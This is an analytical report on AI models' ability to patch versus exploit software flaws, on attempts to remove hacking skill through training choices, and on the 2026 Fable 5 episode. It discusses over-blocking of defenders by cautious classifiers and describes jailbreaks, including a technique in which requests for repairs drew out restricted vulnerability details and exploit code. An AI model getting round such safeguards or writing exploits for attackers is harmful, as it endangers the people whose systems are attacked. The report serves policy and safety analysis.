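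When the researchers read patches that had passed every check, even the strict ones, they found that about 7 per cent of those from Codex still left part of the flaw's cause in place. It is harder for a maintainer with a new flaw to judge a patch than it was for the researchers, because no reference patch exists yet to compare it with.

### Six recent flaws that are hard to fix

The password-manager company 1Password avoided the problem of memory by using flaws disclosed only weeks earlier. For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet began work in May 2026 and chose six flaws made public since late March in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, and three other widely used programs. Each flaw was serious and had an official fix that changed several files, functions or routes through the code. FLAWED stands for "Fix-Like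 Artifacts with Embedded Defects".

The models were ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both in versions for approved security users. Each model worked in three modes: writing a patch in a single attempt, revising it using a program that tested for the flaw, or exploring freely. The researchers combined these modes with nine sets of instructions per flaw, some of which contained wrong information, as real bug reports do. They ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 6,480 attempts, and excluded 400 in which the model seemed to have looked for the official patch.

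Mierczuk and colleagues counted a patch as a full fix only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and made no erroneous change to the program's behaviour. They had expected the models to manage this more than two-thirds of the time. According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the outcomes were:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
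|---|---|
| Full fix | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The rate of full fixes rose to 31 per cent with carefully checked guidance and fell to 15 per cent with wrong guidance. Misleading bug reports therefore lead to fewer full fixes, but most attempts failed even without them. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gives a success rate of 47 per cent, which seems to include the patches that changed the program's behaviour.

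Many patches covered only some of the vulnerable routes through the code. Others rejected valid input as well as malicious input, or replaced a list of permitted items with a list of forbidden ones, which is weaker because an attacker can use anything that nobody thought to forbid. More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile. Spring AI, for example, passed user input to a component that would run it as code. The sound repair was to replace that component with a restricted one, but both models often disabled certain characters in the input instead. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality* puts the share of robust repairs at 17 per cent.

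Six flaws are a very small sample, even with repeated attempts at each, and results varied widely between them. The researchers picked the flaws because they were complicated, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary bugs with one-line repairs. The grading is also open to question. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model graded it too, and the study averaged the two verdicts. People reviewed cases where the models disagreed, but an error that both models made would have gone unnoticed. After criticism, 1Password also accepts that its limits on tools and cost may have held the agents back.

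Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.8, which passed every check on 57 per cent of the tasks in *PatchBench*. The much lower rate in FLAWED is therefore probably due more to the choice of flaws, the misleading instructions and the stricter definition of success than to any weakness in the models. FLAWED did not test whether the models could exploit the same six flaws, so it cannot show whether they would have been better at exploiting them than at repairing them.

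### Finding and fixing without directions

Most of these repair tests give the agent a starting point. An agent that audits a program has to find the flaw itself, as in the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams ran fully automatic systems on 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together, the teams found 86 per cent of these flaws and patched 68 per cent, according to DARPA, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. The average cost was about $152 per task.

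Many summaries instead give figures of 77 per cent found and 61 per cent patched, sometimes as if one system had achieved them. Those figures also describe all seven teams together. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams found 54 and patched 43 of 70 flaws. *PatchBench* gives the number of planted flaws as 63, and the same counts are 86 and 68 per cent of that, so only the total seems to have changed. If so, the teams patched about 80 per cent of the flaws they found.

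The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C. Passing the kind of test used in the competition did not guarantee a correct patch. *PatchBench* cites a study in which 16 to 38 per cent of the patches from the winning team and from Claude Code were wrong although they had passed every automatic check.

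A year later, these specialised systems had lost their advantage. *PatchBench* ran the top three with current models, and they solved 48.4, 42.7 and 29.6 per cent of its tasks, fewer than Codex did with the same GPT-5.6 Sol. The winner was designed when models planned badly, so one of its components is allowed to change only one function per patch. Such rules, which helped weaker models, now hinder stronger ones.

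Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) argue in *CWE-bench* that research on AI and security has concentrated too much on attack. They trace this to the ease of scoring exploits, which let researchers build large offensive benchmarks quickly. Tests of repair simplified the task. PATCHEVAL has 230 tasks in three programming languages that an agent can run in a test environment, but it describes the flaw to the agent and uses public flaws whose fixes the model may have seen. *PatchBench* gives the agent a proof of concept and covers only memory errors. Neither shows whether an agent could secure an unfamiliar program on its own.

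CWE-bench is meant to test that. Its 250 tasks are based on real open-source projects in eight languages, into which the researchers inserted new flaws of 185 kinds. The agent learns what the system is for and what threats it faces, but not what is wrong, where, or in how many places. It has an hour and no internet access. A patch passes only if it blocks the researchers' exploits and the program's existing functions still work. The researchers checked every task by hand and made sure that copying the project's historical patch would fail.

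| Agent's model | Average success per attempt | At least one success in four attempts | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

These repair scores, from November 2026, are the most recent available. In 2025 the best agent in BountyBench found a flaw unaided in one task out of eight. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but agents have clearly become much better at working without directions. DeepSeek's model succeeds more than half the time for four cents, so a small project could afford to run it after every change. However, the flaws in the 2026 tasks were inserted on purpose, and they may be easier to notice than flaws that have survived years of review.

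The score for four attempts counts a task as solved if any of the four patches is good, and the benchmark's verifier identifies which one. But a maintainer with four different patches and no such verifier would still have to choose. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all four attempts in 138 tasks, more than any other model, so a maintainer who takes its first patch depends less on luck. Claude Opus 5.5 solved more tasks overall but was less consistent.

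The case for measuring defence is good, particularly if developers also train on such tests. Verifiers as thorough as those in CWE-bench could make automatic rewards favour attack less. But the resulting skill would not be purely defensive, because an agent must find hidden flaws in unfamiliar code to do well on CWE-bench, and that ability is also useful to attackers. The benchmark also cannot show that defence lags behind attack, because it has no exploit task for comparison.

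### How much of the gap is real?

Much of the difference between attack and repair scores comes from the help agents receive. In SEC-bench and in the patch-only half of CyberGym-E2E, the patching agent starts with a proof of concept, whereas the attacking agent has to create one. The fairest comparison probably comes from the five command-line agents in BountyBench, which received the details of each flaw in both tasks and had no special tools for editing code. They averaged 47.5 per cent on exploits and 48 per cent on patches. Because the test used models from early 2025 and only 40 flaws, it is weak evidence about today's models, but it shows no sign of a built-in advantage for either side.

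Finding the flaw is often the hardest part of both exploiting and repairing software. When an agent in CyberGym-E2E fails to patch a program because it never found anything wrong, an attacker relying on the same agent would have failed too. Such cases therefore aren't evidence that AI is bad at repair in particular.

The way researchers check success distorts the scores for both repair and attack. Codex looked almost perfect at repair when researchers checked its patches against a single proof of concept, but about two-fifths of the patches were inadequate. In attack tests, a crash or a theft from a test blockchain may fall far short of a real intrusion, as the 110 failures on real smart contracts suggest. No published study has yet applied strict tests to both the exploits and the patches that one current model produces for the same set of flaws, so any single figure for the gap between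 the two skills would be a guess.

Even after allowing for all this, an attacker can tell more easily than a defender when the work is done. An attacker can run a cheap model a hundred times, discard 99 failures and keep the exploit that works. A defender who generates a hundred patches may have dozens that pass every available test, including some that leave the flaw open or break the program in ways the tests miss. The same success rate per attempt is therefore more useful to the attacker. This difference matters least for simple flaws that can be repaired where the crash occurs, which agents now handle well, and most when the cause is far from the symptom or the repair has to cover several routes. On these harder repairs, the best agents still fail on about 40 per cent of the tasks in *PatchBench* and about three-quarters of the attempts in FLAWED.

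Anthropic, whose model was one of the two in FLAWED, told 1Password that generating patches has outpaced verifying them. Anthropic recommends testing patches by running them instead of having a model read them, and keeping human experts as the final reviewers. If Anthropic is right, better tests could help defenders a lot even if the models stopped improving. P2PATCH, for example, attacks each patch again before accepting it.

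## Can the skill of attacking be kept out of a model?

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was so good at hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not explicitly train the model to hack. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model much better at writing patches.

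Only a month earlier, Anthropic had described its model Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The company tested Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on a set of already patched flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs websites' programs. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

A model can learn about hacking without being taught it deliberately. Anthropic trains its models partly on text from the public internet, which includes security warnings, accounts of old attacks and course notes for penetration testers. Ordinary programming training also teaches a model to guess why a program fails, run it and try again, which is much the same way exploit writers work. Nobody outside the company can check the claim about Mythos Preview directly, but two later Anthropic models make it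 more believable.

### Two attempts to hold the skill back

Shortly after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. It said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means weakening them while leaving its other skills alone. It did not describe these methods or say how well they worked. It did call Opus 4.7 a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering.

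The published scores show little sign of a reduction. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, each asking a model to trigger a known flaw from a description of it. In the chart Anthropic published with Opus 4.7, the new model scored 73.1 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 73.8 per cent. A successful reduction would look roughly like a small fall in this score alongside a rise in coding ability, but 0.7 points is only about ten tasks. About a week earlier, Anthropic had reported a score of only 67 per cent for Opus 4.6 in the *system card* for Mythos Preview, the report on abilities and risks that it publishes with each new model. The way the company ran the test therefore seems to have affected the score far more than the experiment did.

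There was almost no skill at writing exploits to reduce. Opus 4.7 wrote a complete exploit in 1.2 per cent of 250 attempts at a standard version of the Firefox test, according to Anthropic's system card for the next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.8. Without scores for a version of Opus 4.7 made without the experiment, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the reduction failed or held back a skill that would otherwise have grown.

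With its next two models in the series, the company tried something simpler. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, confirms that it intentionally avoided training either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 attributes whatever cyber skill the model has to general gains in ability. These gains were large, as the results with all safeguards switched off show:

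| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

In the OSS-Fuzz test, a model has to find a flaw in an up-to-date open-source program and get as close as it can to a working exploit. It starts from one of about 830 entry points, with no hint about the flaw. Opus 5 found flaws almost exactly as often as Mythos 5 but completed fewer than a third as many exploits, though both counts are small.

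Anthropic interprets the Firefox results the same way, concluding that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. The claim about finding flaws is doubtful, because the test supplies the crashes at the start and gives partial credit only once a model has gained some control over the program. The gap in exploitation is smaller on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs websites' code in Google's Chrome. Opus 5 wrote 99 complete exploits and Mythos 5 wrote 132, while the earlier Opus 4.8 wrote two.

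Opus 5 is about as good at programming as the model behind Mythos 5 but clearly worse at writing exploits. Anthropic (2026) describes Mythos 5 and the public Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable 5 that block high-risk work. On CursorBench, a coding test, Opus 5 came within 0.5 per cent of Fable 5's best score. On Frontier-Bench, which tests software engineering, Opus 5 beat every other model and more than doubled the score of Opus 4.8. The coding comparison may slightly understate Fable 5's ability, because its classifiers step in more often than those on Opus 5, and in Anthropic's run of Frontier-Bench the weaker Opus 4.8 took over whenever a classifier blocked a request.

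In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes Opus 5's weakness at stringing exploits together partly to the missing cyber training. In ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, Opus 5 stays close to Mythos 5 when both have two hours but falls behind when both have six.

Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 5 had explicit cyber training, but Mythos Preview wrote complete Firefox exploits in 71 per cent of attempts, compared with 52 per cent for Opus 5. Unless Anthropic was much stricter about what it left out of Opus 5, something else must explain most of that gap. Mythos Preview may just be stronger in ways that coding benchmarks do not measure. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are easier to compare, since Anthropic left cyber training out of both. Opus 4.8 wrote complete Firefox exploits in 22 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131, so better general ability was enough to multiply the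 rate by six.

### Eight attempts out of ten

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested an early version of Opus 5 on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. This result, which Anthropic reprints in the system card, seems to contradict the idea that Opus 5 is a weaker attacker.

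Mythos Preview's best-known result on the same simulation, 3 out of 10, comes from an early version of the model, tested in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. That version had the same limit as Opus 5, 100 million *tokens* (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), but comparing their results overstates the difference between the two models. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between six and Opus 5's eight is well within what chance would produce.

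The newer version of Mythos Preview scored 3 out of 10 in a different simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system. Opus 5 has never completed it. A third simulation, "Doing Life", has a network like the one in "The Last Ones" but with some basic defences, such as anti-virus software on every machine. No model has completed "Doing Life". Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any other model, but on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. AISI judges the three models to be similarly capable of attacking a small, weakly protected network once they are inside it.

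This is compatible with the gap in exploit development, because the two kinds of test require different skills. AISI fills its simulated networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An intruder mostly has to notice known weaknesses and link them over many steps, which requires patience and planning more than a new exploit against a modern browser. The simulations also have no active defenders to respond to alarms.

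CyScenarioBench, a private test by the security firm Irregular, includes monitoring that responds to the attack and simulated employees with varying security awareness. Mythos 5 completed 47.0 per cent of the challenges, Opus 5 33.7 per cent, and Opus 4.8 24.4 per cent. Opus 5 therefore seems weaker than Mythos 5 at attacking targets that resist.

AISI's results still count against trying to make a model safe by leaving out cyber training. Chauvin expects live intrusion to favour attackers more than any other part of security work. On poorly protected networks, like those of many small organisations, Opus 5 is about as good at live intrusion as the models that Anthropic restricts.

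### Removing knowledge on purpose

Leaving out cyber exercises is a mild measure, and researchers have tested more thorough ones. In the experiments below, they removed medicine, biology or Spanish from small models to learn whether a developer can take out one body of knowledge without damaging the rest. None of these experiments involved coding.

The most direct method is to filter the unwanted material out of the training data. Developers usually filter whole documents, so they lose a useful textbook if they reject it for one dangerous page. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98 per cent of documents about hazardous biology. Only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous, and using it meant discarding more than 8 per cent of the training data.

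Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered training data much more finely. They tried to produce models that were bad at medicine but still good at related subjects such as biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous skills, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show those skills. A classifier marked the individual medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model received these tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. In another, a blank marker replaced them.

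The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Rathi and Radford measured the loss of medical skill by how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model to the same standard on medical text. After token filtering, the largest model was only as good as an unfiltered one trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to cutting the computing power to about a thirtieth. The token-filtered model did no better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, but didn't get noticeably worse at other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, but commercial models are far larger than any of these.

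Filtering works badly if the classifier misses too much. *Selective gradient masking*, the method that Shilov and colleagues propose, is meant to tolerate such mistakes. The model may learn the unwanted subject, but the researchers steer what it learns into a small reserved group of parameters, which they later erase. During training they treat each piece of text according to its label:

| Label on the training text | Reserved parameters while the model reads it | Parameters that change |
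|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | In use | Only the reserved ones |
| Wanted subject | Set to zero | Only the others |
| No label | In use | All |

The first rule keeps the unwanted subject out of the main part of the model, and the second trains that part to work without the reserved parameters. After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved parameters to zero. Unlabelled text about the unwanted subject could have changed any parameter, but it mostly changed the reserved ones, presumably because they already handled that subject.

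Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the Spanish. When they deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled, filtering quickly became less effective. Masking lost less of its effectiveness, but it left the model's English slightly worse than filtering did. They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and removed biology. For any given loss of biology, masking preserved more of the model's other knowledge than filtering did, but it made training about 6 per cent less efficient.

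*Unlearning* adjusts a finished model until it performs badly on a chosen subject. A developer can apply it without repeating months of training, but the knowledge often remains in the model in a suppressed form. Shilov and colleagues list studies that recovered this knowledge by rephrasing questions, tricking the model, or training it a little further on something unrelated.

They also measured how much biology text each model had to read to become as good at biology as a model that had never lost the subject. After unlearning with a leading method called RMU, a model needed 13 million tokens. The model with masking needed 92 million, as did a strictly filtered model, trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model trained without the biology articles but with the others needed 85 million. Masking was therefore as hard to reverse as strict filtering,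 but it spared the neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford similarly found token filtering ten times more resistant to retraining than a leading unlearning method.

This resistance matters most for models whose parameters anyone can download, because users can retrain them at will. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can refuse to let customers retrain it.

### Why coding may be different

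A classifier would have much more trouble recognising the knowledge behind an attack than recognising a sentence about heart medication or a sentence in Spanish. A model that reads a description of Heartbleed's missing length check learns how to avoid the mistake, how to repair it and how to look for it in somebody else's program. Deleting every such description would probably make the model write less secure code, and the model might still learn the same things from ordinary programming books, which explain what happens when a program reads past the end of its data.

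The experiments also measured mainly what the models knew, by testing how well they predicted text or answered questions. An agent that attacks software can make up for missing knowledge by running the program, observing what happens and changing its approach. If it has internet access, it can also look up a technique that its developer filtered out. Developers teach much of the persistence this requires after the initial training on text, by rewarding success at programming tasks, and filtering the text would not affect that stage.

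For these reasons, the same methods would probably achieve less against attack skills than the numbers from medicine and biology suggest, though that doesn't mean they would fail. A useful experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one of them without material on writing exploits, and compare how well each finds, exploits and repairs flaws. Anthropic may have done something similar in its work on Opus 4.7, but its public account describes only what it intended to do.

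### By-product or separate craft

The evidence for treating attack skill as a by-product of coding skill comes mainly from Anthropic's own models. Mythos Preview became good at writing exploits without explicit training, and Opus 5 improved enormously on Opus 4.8, also without explicit training. We would also expect this because attackers and defenders share the first steps of their work, so any training that improves those steps helps both.

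A possible reply is that developing exploits is a more specialised craft than discovering flaws. Modern browsers and operating systems have several layers of protection that make memory errors hard to abuse, and exploit writers know tricks for getting past them that ordinary programmers never need. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and combine these into a complete attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, also treats discovery and exploit development separately. If the craft depends on a recognisable body of writing, a developer could try to filter that writing out of the training data and keep the rest.

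The scores partly support this reply. Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but could exploit almost none of them, and Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 at discovery in the OSS-Fuzz test but trails well behind it in complete exploits. These results show that a model can have one skill without much of the other. But the same results would also appear if both skills grew from the same general ability and exploiting flaws came later because it is harder.

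The rate of complete Firefox exploits rose from 8.8 per cent with Opus 4.8 to 52.4 per cent with Opus 5. If exploit development depended on special training, the rate should have stayed low in models that never received any, even as they became better programmers. The rise is therefore fairly strong evidence that leaving out cyber training cannot hold exploit skill down for long. It does not test deliberate removal by filtering or masking, which might still work on the specialised parts of exploit development.

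Even successfully removing the skill of attacking from a model would protect some kinds of software much better than others. Turning a memory error in a browser into a reliable exploit may take months of expert work, so a model that could only find the error would be much less dangerous. In the invoice shop, anybody who notices the missing check can abuse it at once, so a model that can find and explain this kind of flaw gives an attacker nearly everything they need.

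Removing the skill would also hurt defenders, who use proofs of concept to confirm reports and test patches. ExploitBench divides exploitation into 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code and reproducing a crash to running any program the attacker likes. These stages give a rough idea of which skills a developer might remove. The early ones are enough for much of a maintainer's work, while the later ones are mainly useful to attackers and professional testers. Nobody yet knows whether training can remove the later skills while keeping the early ones.

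For now, leaving out cyber training seems to delay a model's skill at attacking by months at most. Opus 5 went on general sale three and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and its success rate on the Firefox exploits was almost three-quarters of Mythos Preview's. Anthropic put safety classifiers in front of Opus 5 to block requests for exploits, rather than rely on having left out the training to keep attackers from using the model.

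## Can a filter separate defensive requests from offensive ones?

Claude Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, so it has all of that model's skill at attacking software, but anyone can buy access to it. Anthropic relies heavily on safety classifiers to keep the public from using that skill. It also trains the model to decline dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

### How the classifiers sort requests

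Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes three kinds of request. The classifiers let benign requests through and block harmful ones, such as a request to build an exploit chain. They also block ambiguous requests, which clearly concern security but could serve defence, such as a request to search for vulnerabilities.

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the *safety margin*. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users. When a classifier blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 normally answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

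After the model's first weeks on sale, Anthropic published a finer division into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block |
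| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as the safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

The top and bottom rows are fairly easy to tell apart. The middle rows are much harder, because the line between them depends on how difficult a flaw is to find, which nobody knows until someone has found it. A request to check a program looks the same whether the program contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that experts have missed for 20 years.

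The line between what a filter should allow and block also moves as other models improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java library that became public in December 2021. A model that revealed it that month would have given attackers something new, but it would not today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

Anthropic says that legitimate high-risk work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authority. Users can state both in a request, but the statement isn't proof. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly models handle such statements. The researchers, most of them at Irregular, gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, with different introductions. All three refused one request and carried out the other.

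Linder and colleagues propose judging a request only by its content and ignoring its stated purpose. Experts would rate how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do, and how much expertise the answer supplies. They would weigh these ratings against how much the answer could help a defender and how often legitimate users make such requests. Scanning private code for common flaws would count as a minimal contribution to an attack, writing exploits for those flaws as a meaningful one, and finding and attacking targets as nearly all of the work.

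This would make decisions more consistent, but the ratings are expert judgements. As the paper acknowledges, rating requests one at a time can miss harm that builds up over many of them. The scheme would also underrate a scan that finds a flaw as easy to abuse as the one in the invoice shop.

### Ninety attackers and five hundred defenders

Even an accurate filter blocks many defenders if attackers are rare. Suppose that a model receives 100,000 requests about software security in a day, and that 100 of them come from attackers. Its developer can choose between two settings:

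| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' requests blocked, out of 100 | 90 | 99 |
| Share of defenders' requests blocked | 0.5% | 5% |
| Defenders' requests blocked, out of 99,900 | about 500 | about 5,000 |
| Defenders blocked for each attacker blocked | about 6 | about 50 |

With the narrow margin, the filter lets through 99.5 per cent of defenders, but about 85 per cent of the requests it blocks come from defenders. Widening the margin stops nine more attackers but blocks about 4,500 more defenders, or about 500 for each extra attacker stopped.

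That trade-off could still be worthwhile. If each of those 500 people loses ten minutes, the total is about 83 hours of work, a small loss compared with a ransomware attack on a hospital. The trade-off looks much worse if some of them give up and leave a flaw open. The example also overstates the filter's benefit by assuming that every blocked attacker gives up. An attacker has good reason to try again with different wording or a different model, while a programmer casually checking her code may not bother.

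### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. This figure covers all filtered subjects, including biology and chemistry.

Before the release, outside researchers had looked for a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A programme that paid for such discoveries produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for a wide range of harmful tasks, in over 1,000 hours. Anthropic said that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes that result more strongly, saying that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks by agents within days.

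Researchers at Amazon then found that asking the model for repairs could get it to reveal information about vulnerabilities that Anthropic had meant the filter to withhold. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating an exploit. According to a person close to the White House, Amazon told the government about this (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

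On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. CNAS says the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser quoted in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thinks the real aim was a general shutdown and export law was simply the available tool.

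On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. However, it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not say how much more often.

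### How serious was the bypass?

The administration considered the workaround more serious than Anthropic did. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the restricted model's full hacking abilities. If so, anyone with a subscription could have used abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. The administration would then have had good reason to act before every detail was clear, because any exploits the model had already written would still exist after it was switched off.

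Officials also complained about Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, with no details.

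The government may have had another motive for the order. Albergotti reported, from one unnamed source, that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was an important reason for the order, arguments about the filter address only part of the government's case.

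In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, because the law did not require it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order itself.

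On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the disclosed flaws as minor, relatively simple and already known. In the company's later tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had bypassed only the safety margin, where the filter blocks work that is unlikely to be dangerous.

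This is good evidence that the answers in the report were worth little to an attacker, but weaker evidence about the technique. According to Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist to whom Anthropic had shown the report, the researchers tested it on flaws that were already public and flaws they had planted. Such tests can't show whether the same kind of request would have revealed a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find, which is what the government had most reason to fear. Anthropic says government testers have since examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

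Moussouris raises a more basic objection in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs. She argues that nobody can remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. Defenders need a model to repair the flaws in a file, explain why each repair matters, and write tests to confirm that the patch works. The model has to find each flaw before it can repair it, and the tests are often proof-of-concept exploits.

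Anthropic's categories treat fixing a known flaw as benign and finding a difficult one as high-risk dual use. A programmer who asks for repairs to code that nobody has examined may be asking for both. A filter could let the model make the repair without explaining it, but anyone could compare the old code with the new and see what changed. The programmer would also have a patch that she could not easily check.

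Moussouris has proved partly right. Anthropic blocked the reported technique, which she had said nobody could meaningfully fix, but ordinary debugging got worse, as she had predicted. There is no published figure for how much worse, so the effect could be anything from a nuisance to a serious loss.

Anthropic and several other companies have since drafted a scale for judging jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating regardless of its other scores. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would presumably get that rating. CNAS proposes fairly similar criteria but wants the government to run the assessment, which would keep companies from judging their own products'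 failures.

### An earlier rule that caught defenders

Export controls had caught defensive work before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civil and military uses. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software". Moussouris, who later served on the American team that renegotiated the controls, says the wording was so broad that it covered vulnerability disclosure, incident response and coordinated defence.

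The rules caused difficulty because defenders share the same material as attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product made abroad may have to send the maker a proof of concept, and a company under attack may send a sample of the intruder's tools to specialists in another country. According to Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, the rules as first written would have required an export licence for this kind of sharing, even though hours can matter. The technical experts spent years renegotiating the text before they won exemptions for defensive activity.

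The amendment suggests that rules can separate defence from attack to some extent, but it did so by describing an activity, such as reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it. Investigators can check afterwards whether somebody was doing that. A classifier has to decide within seconds from the text alone, so anyone could use an exemption for people who report flaws by claiming to be one.

Moussouris and Swire also compare the Fable 5 order with the 1990s, when American law treated strong encryption as a munition. Moussouris writes that browsers and websites used weaker encryption as a result, and that attackers benefited. The comparison is only partly fair, because encryption mostly protects whoever uses it, whereas a model that writes exploits can directly harm other people. The Wassenaar controls are the closer precedent because they dealt with the same tools and the same mixture of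 uses.

### What false positives cost defenders

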